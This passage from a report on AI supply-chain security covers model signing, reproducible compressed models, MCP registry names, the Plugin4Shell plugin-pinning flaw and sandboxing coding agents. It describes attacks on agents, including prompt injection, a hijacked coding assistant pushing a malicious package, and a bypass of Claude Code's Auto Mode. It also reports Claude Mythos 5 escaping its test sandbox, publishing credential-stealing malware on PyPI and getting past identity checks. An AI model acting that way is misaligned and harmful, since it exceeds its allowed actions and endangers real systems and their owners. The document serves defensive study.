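Signing can take publishers almost no effort. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle signed each model during upload, under the uploader's identity, and showed users the result. OpenSSF argues that users would no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or a spoofed account. But the owner of "facebook-llama" would also have received a valid signature and the same "signed" status. Kaggle's access controls would have kept that owner from signing as Meta, so the system helps users who read the name and know which one is right. A signature made at upload also cannot show that the file is unchanged since training, which is why Sigstore prefers to sign models when training ends.

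Supporters of signing also want to use it to investigate after an attack. If a company discovers that a model is malicious, reliable records of the models derived from it would help find everyone affected. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, is working towards such tamper-proof records, according to its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025).

NVIDIA signs all the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue, and HiddenLayer reports that Kaggle is adopting the standard too. No published figure seems to exist for the share of all public models that had a signature in 2026.

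A signature also helps only if someone checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) found that companies still had to arrange this check themselves when deploying a model. KServe, a widely used program for running models on groups of servers, downloads a model from storage or Hugging Face and starts it without verifying the files. Kliukovkin has proposed adding the check to KServe.

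Hashing a model as it downloads takes too little time to justify skipping the check. In Kliukovkin's tests, it added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas hashing in a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. For a 140-gigabyte model that took about 41 minutes to download, 0.1% would be less than three seconds. However, the proposed check happens only once, and another program with access to the same storage could still alter the files afterwards.

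Publisher verification was initially very rare. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) found that 199 of 6,243 organisations on the site (3.2%) had proved they controlled an associated web domain. Only 132 of 63,182 model repositories (0.2%) had any signed changes.

With so few verified publishers, a missing badge was little evidence that an organisation was an impostor. If nearly all of those organisations were honest and no impostor could get a badge, a missing badge multiplied the odds that an organisation was an impostor by only 1.03. If 95% of the honest organisations had been verified, it would have multiplied them by 20. Signatures have the same problem, since a company cannot comfortably refuse unsigned models until most honest publishers sign theirs.

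### Compressed copies and unsigned parts

Many people run a smaller copy of a model, with less precise weights, that fits on an ordinary computer. Someone other than the model's developer usually made this copy, and the developer's signature does not cover it because its hash differs from that of the released files. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the copy's maker could sign it, but could sign a backdoored copy just as easily.

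A stronger check is to repeat the compression and see whether the hashes match. Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most downloaded repositories in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, and excluded two that contained no weights. For 148 of the remaining 198, the original weights and other source data were available. But by the researchers' criteria, none of the 198 recorded everything an outsider would need to repeat the compression, and only 19 listed the version of the compression program.

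The missing information is often minor. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories and succeeded with only one when they relied on the published descriptions. They succeeded with seven on a standard PC processor after they also specified the precision used for each table of weights and a setting that determines how the compression program rounds.

The rounding setting matters because a processor can round after each step of a calculation or only at the end. Suppose it keeps two significant digits and calculates 1.1 × 1.1 − 1.2. The answer is 0 if it rounds 1.21 to 1.2 before subtracting, but 0.01 if it rounds only at the end. Small differences like this can change which compressed value the program assigns to a weight.

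Using the same rounding everywhere made the results identical on both systems Liu and Tsai compared, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model they tested for it. Publishers could therefore make their copies verifiable with little drawback. Accepting a copy that is only close to the expected one would be risky, because an attacker could alter about 0.2% of the weights without exceeding the normal variation between computers. Even an exact match shows only that nobody tampered with the compression, so if the original weights are malicious, the copy will be too.

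Publishers also sometimes sign the weights but not the smaller files around them. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this omission by changing the templates that prepare a model's input. Signing the whole release and checking it at the time of use would prevent the attack, but publishers on open model sites rarely do so. TrojanPony exploited a similar omission when its signed updater loaded an unsigned library.

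### Verified names for tools and agents

Software registries have moved towards provenance records that identify the process behind a release. According to *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), npm and PyPI let a project register an automated publishing process, which then proves its identity without a stored password, and the release can carry a signed record of that process. Maven Central, a registry for Java software, requires a signature on every file, but the public records examined in the study do not identify the uploader.

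A record of this kind might have exposed the counterfeit Postmark server, since its publisher could not have produced one linking it to Postmark's GitHub project. But Postmark had never published the server on npm, so users had no genuine release to compare it with. They would have had to look for the record and notice that it listed the wrong project.

The official registry for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) ties each server's name to a verified account or domain. Someone who logs in with the GitHub account "alice" can publish only under names that begin with "io.github.alice". A company can instead use its web domain after proving that it controls the domain. Only an organisation's owners can publish under its GitHub name. Ordinary membership used to be enough, so any member could overwrite the organisation's servers.

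This is much stricter than Hugging Face's old practice of letting anyone take an unused company name, but an attacker can still register a plausible domain and publish under it. They might also buy a domain that a publisher has let expire, much as in Model Namespace Reuse.

The registry was still in preview at the end of November 2026. It stores descriptions of servers and links to their code. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, security scanning is the responsibility of the registries that host the code and the marketplaces that reuse the listings. Users are meant to find servers through those marketplaces, so they benefit from the verified name only if the marketplace shows it.

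*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which the agent's software would refuse a server unless a trusted party has signed for it. The software would also reject an expired signer, a server at the wrong address and any tool not on an approved list. The approved list would help when a server passes the signature check but later offers a tool nobody has reviewed.

A2A also lets an operator sign an agent's description, called an agent card, so another agent can detect whether someone has copied the card and changed the web address. This works only if the other agent rejects unsigned cards, because otherwise an attacker can leave the signature out.

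Websites need a way to tell whether a visitor is the agent it claims to be. A visiting program normally identifies itself with a line of text, which any other program can copy. Web Bot Auth, a standard that internet engineers have been developing, replaces this claim with a signature. The agent's operator publishes a public key on its own website, and the agent signs its requests with the matching secret key. Each signature is tied to the site being visited and soon expires, so a copy is of little use elsewhere or later.

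A website can then admit a known company's shopping agent and block programs that imitate it. But the signature only identifies the operator and doesn't show who is influencing the agent. If a prompt injection has made the agent order something for an attacker, its requests will still carry a genuine signature.

### Plugin4Shell

Version pinning is the usual protection against a component that changes after review. On GitHub and similar sites, the identifier of a saved version is a hash of its contents. A marketplace can review one version of a plugin, record its identifier and tell agents to install only that version.

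In September 2026 AIR reported a flaw, which it named Plugin4Shell, in four leading coding agents. The agents requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that they had received it. An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request lead to different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version. One variant used branches, which are movable labels for versions in a repository. If a branch had the same name as the pinned identifier, the agent could follow the branch instead.

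Claude Code and Codex updated plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless installed plugin without the user clicking on anything. AIR had told the developers about the flaw in June. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) lists their responses.

| Agent | Developer's response by the September disclosure |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.179 |
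| Codex | OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had not yet released a fix for the program |
| Gemini CLI | Google retired the program and directed users to its successor, Antigravity |

AIR argues that marketplaces could not have solved this on their own. They could have accepted only plugins hosted on GitHub, which rejects branch names that look like version identifiers. But that would have excluded other hosts the agents officially support, and it would not have stopped the variant that affected Gemini CLI. AIR has an interest in this argument, since it sells a competing marketplace and says its customers were safe, but the argument is sound because only the agent can compare what it has just installed with the pin.

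In AIR's headline, "millions of agents affected" means agents with the flaw. The company built working demonstrations but reported no real victims.

Red Hat (2026) notes that when a tool runs on its publisher's server, a plugin can pin only the server's address, so the publisher can change what the server returns without changing the plugin or triggering a new review.

### Confining components and agents

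Users confine components on the assumption that some disguises will succeed. The main principle is least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its task requires. A sandbox enforces this by separating the program from the rest of the computer, for example by hiding files outside one folder and allowing connections only to approved websites.

Trent argues that people should treat a coding agent as untrusted code, because anyone who can influence what it reads may be able to direct what it does. Trent recommends running agents in a sandbox without permanent login keys, and sending their package downloads through a company server that allows only approved packages.

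An intrusion that the security company Mandiant reported in September 2026 illustrates the argument. By Trent's account, an attacker took over a coding assistant's active session at a software company, and the assistant recommended a malicious PyPI package. After someone installed it, the malware stole GitHub login tokens and source code. The attacker then released a worm that spread through about 100 of the company's internal repositories, and planted malware in a package under the company's name.

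A provenance check could have accepted that last package, because it came from the right namespace. Least privilege might have stopped the attack much earlier. If the malware had found only a temporary token for one repository, it could not have used that token to reach the other 99.

Confinement would have weakened many of the earlier attacks too. The counterfeit Privacy Filter would have found no browser passwords in a sandbox that contained only a model and some test data. The presentation skill that uploaded files as a "backup" would have failed if the agent could connect only to approved addresses. These measures work even against malware that is not yet in a scanner's database.

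They help much less when the harmful action is also part of the tool's job. An email tool like the counterfeit Postmark server needs permission to send email, and it would not be very useful if it could write only to a fixed list of people. A company might also have good reasons to approve a public text-sharing site like the one the counterfeit Privacy Filter used, even though attackers can post material there.

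A sandbox also has to protect the agent's settings. Trent describes malware that added itself to the settings of Claude Code or a code editor, so it ran again whenever the user started a session or opened a folder. Removing the original package did not remove these additions.

Sandboxes can also fail. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that models in its cybersecurity tests had reached the real internet after their isolation broke down. In one case Trent recounts, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions that mentioned a nonexistent Python package. The model wrote a package with that name, included code to steal passwords and keys, and published it on PyPI. It had noted in its reasoning that releasing real malware would be wrong, but it continued as if the environment were still simulated.

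The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, and the stolen keys gave access to more of that company's systems. A scanner that runs suspicious packages therefore needs confinement at least as much as an ordinary user's system does. The model also got around PyPI's email and phone verification when it opened its account, which shows that such identity checks can be bypassed.

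### What confinement costs

Restrictions make agents less useful. An agent without internet access cannot read current documentation or install a missing library. CaMeL's loss of seven percentage points in completed tasks is acceptable for an agent that handles bank payments, but some people would find it annoying in one that writes test programs. Somebody also has to decide what each tool may do and update the rules when the work changes.

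A common compromise is to let the agent ask permission before doing anything risky. The user can then allow an unusual but legitimate action that a fixed rule would block. But frequent requests can cause approval fatigue, in which users stop reading what they approve.

The rarity of attacks makes this worse. If an agent asks for permission 50 times a day and one request in 10,000 is harmful, the user will see a harmful request about once every 200 working days. Few people would still be reading carefully by then. An automatic check such as Claude Code's Auto Mode spares users most of these interruptions, but Rehberger's attack got past it.

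Even users who read approval requests carefully can be deceived. The approval window may be incomplete, as in Invariant Labs' demonstration, or the agent may present a malicious step as necessary, as in ClawHavoc.

A sandbox can reduce the number of approval requests, because an action needs no approval if it cannot reach anything valuable. An agent could edit and test code freely inside its own folder, and ask only before it sends data elsewhere, uses a login key or changes its own settings. The approval screen should show the complete action, including every recipient and file. It should take these details from the software that will carry out the action, because a description written by the model may repeat an attacker's claims.
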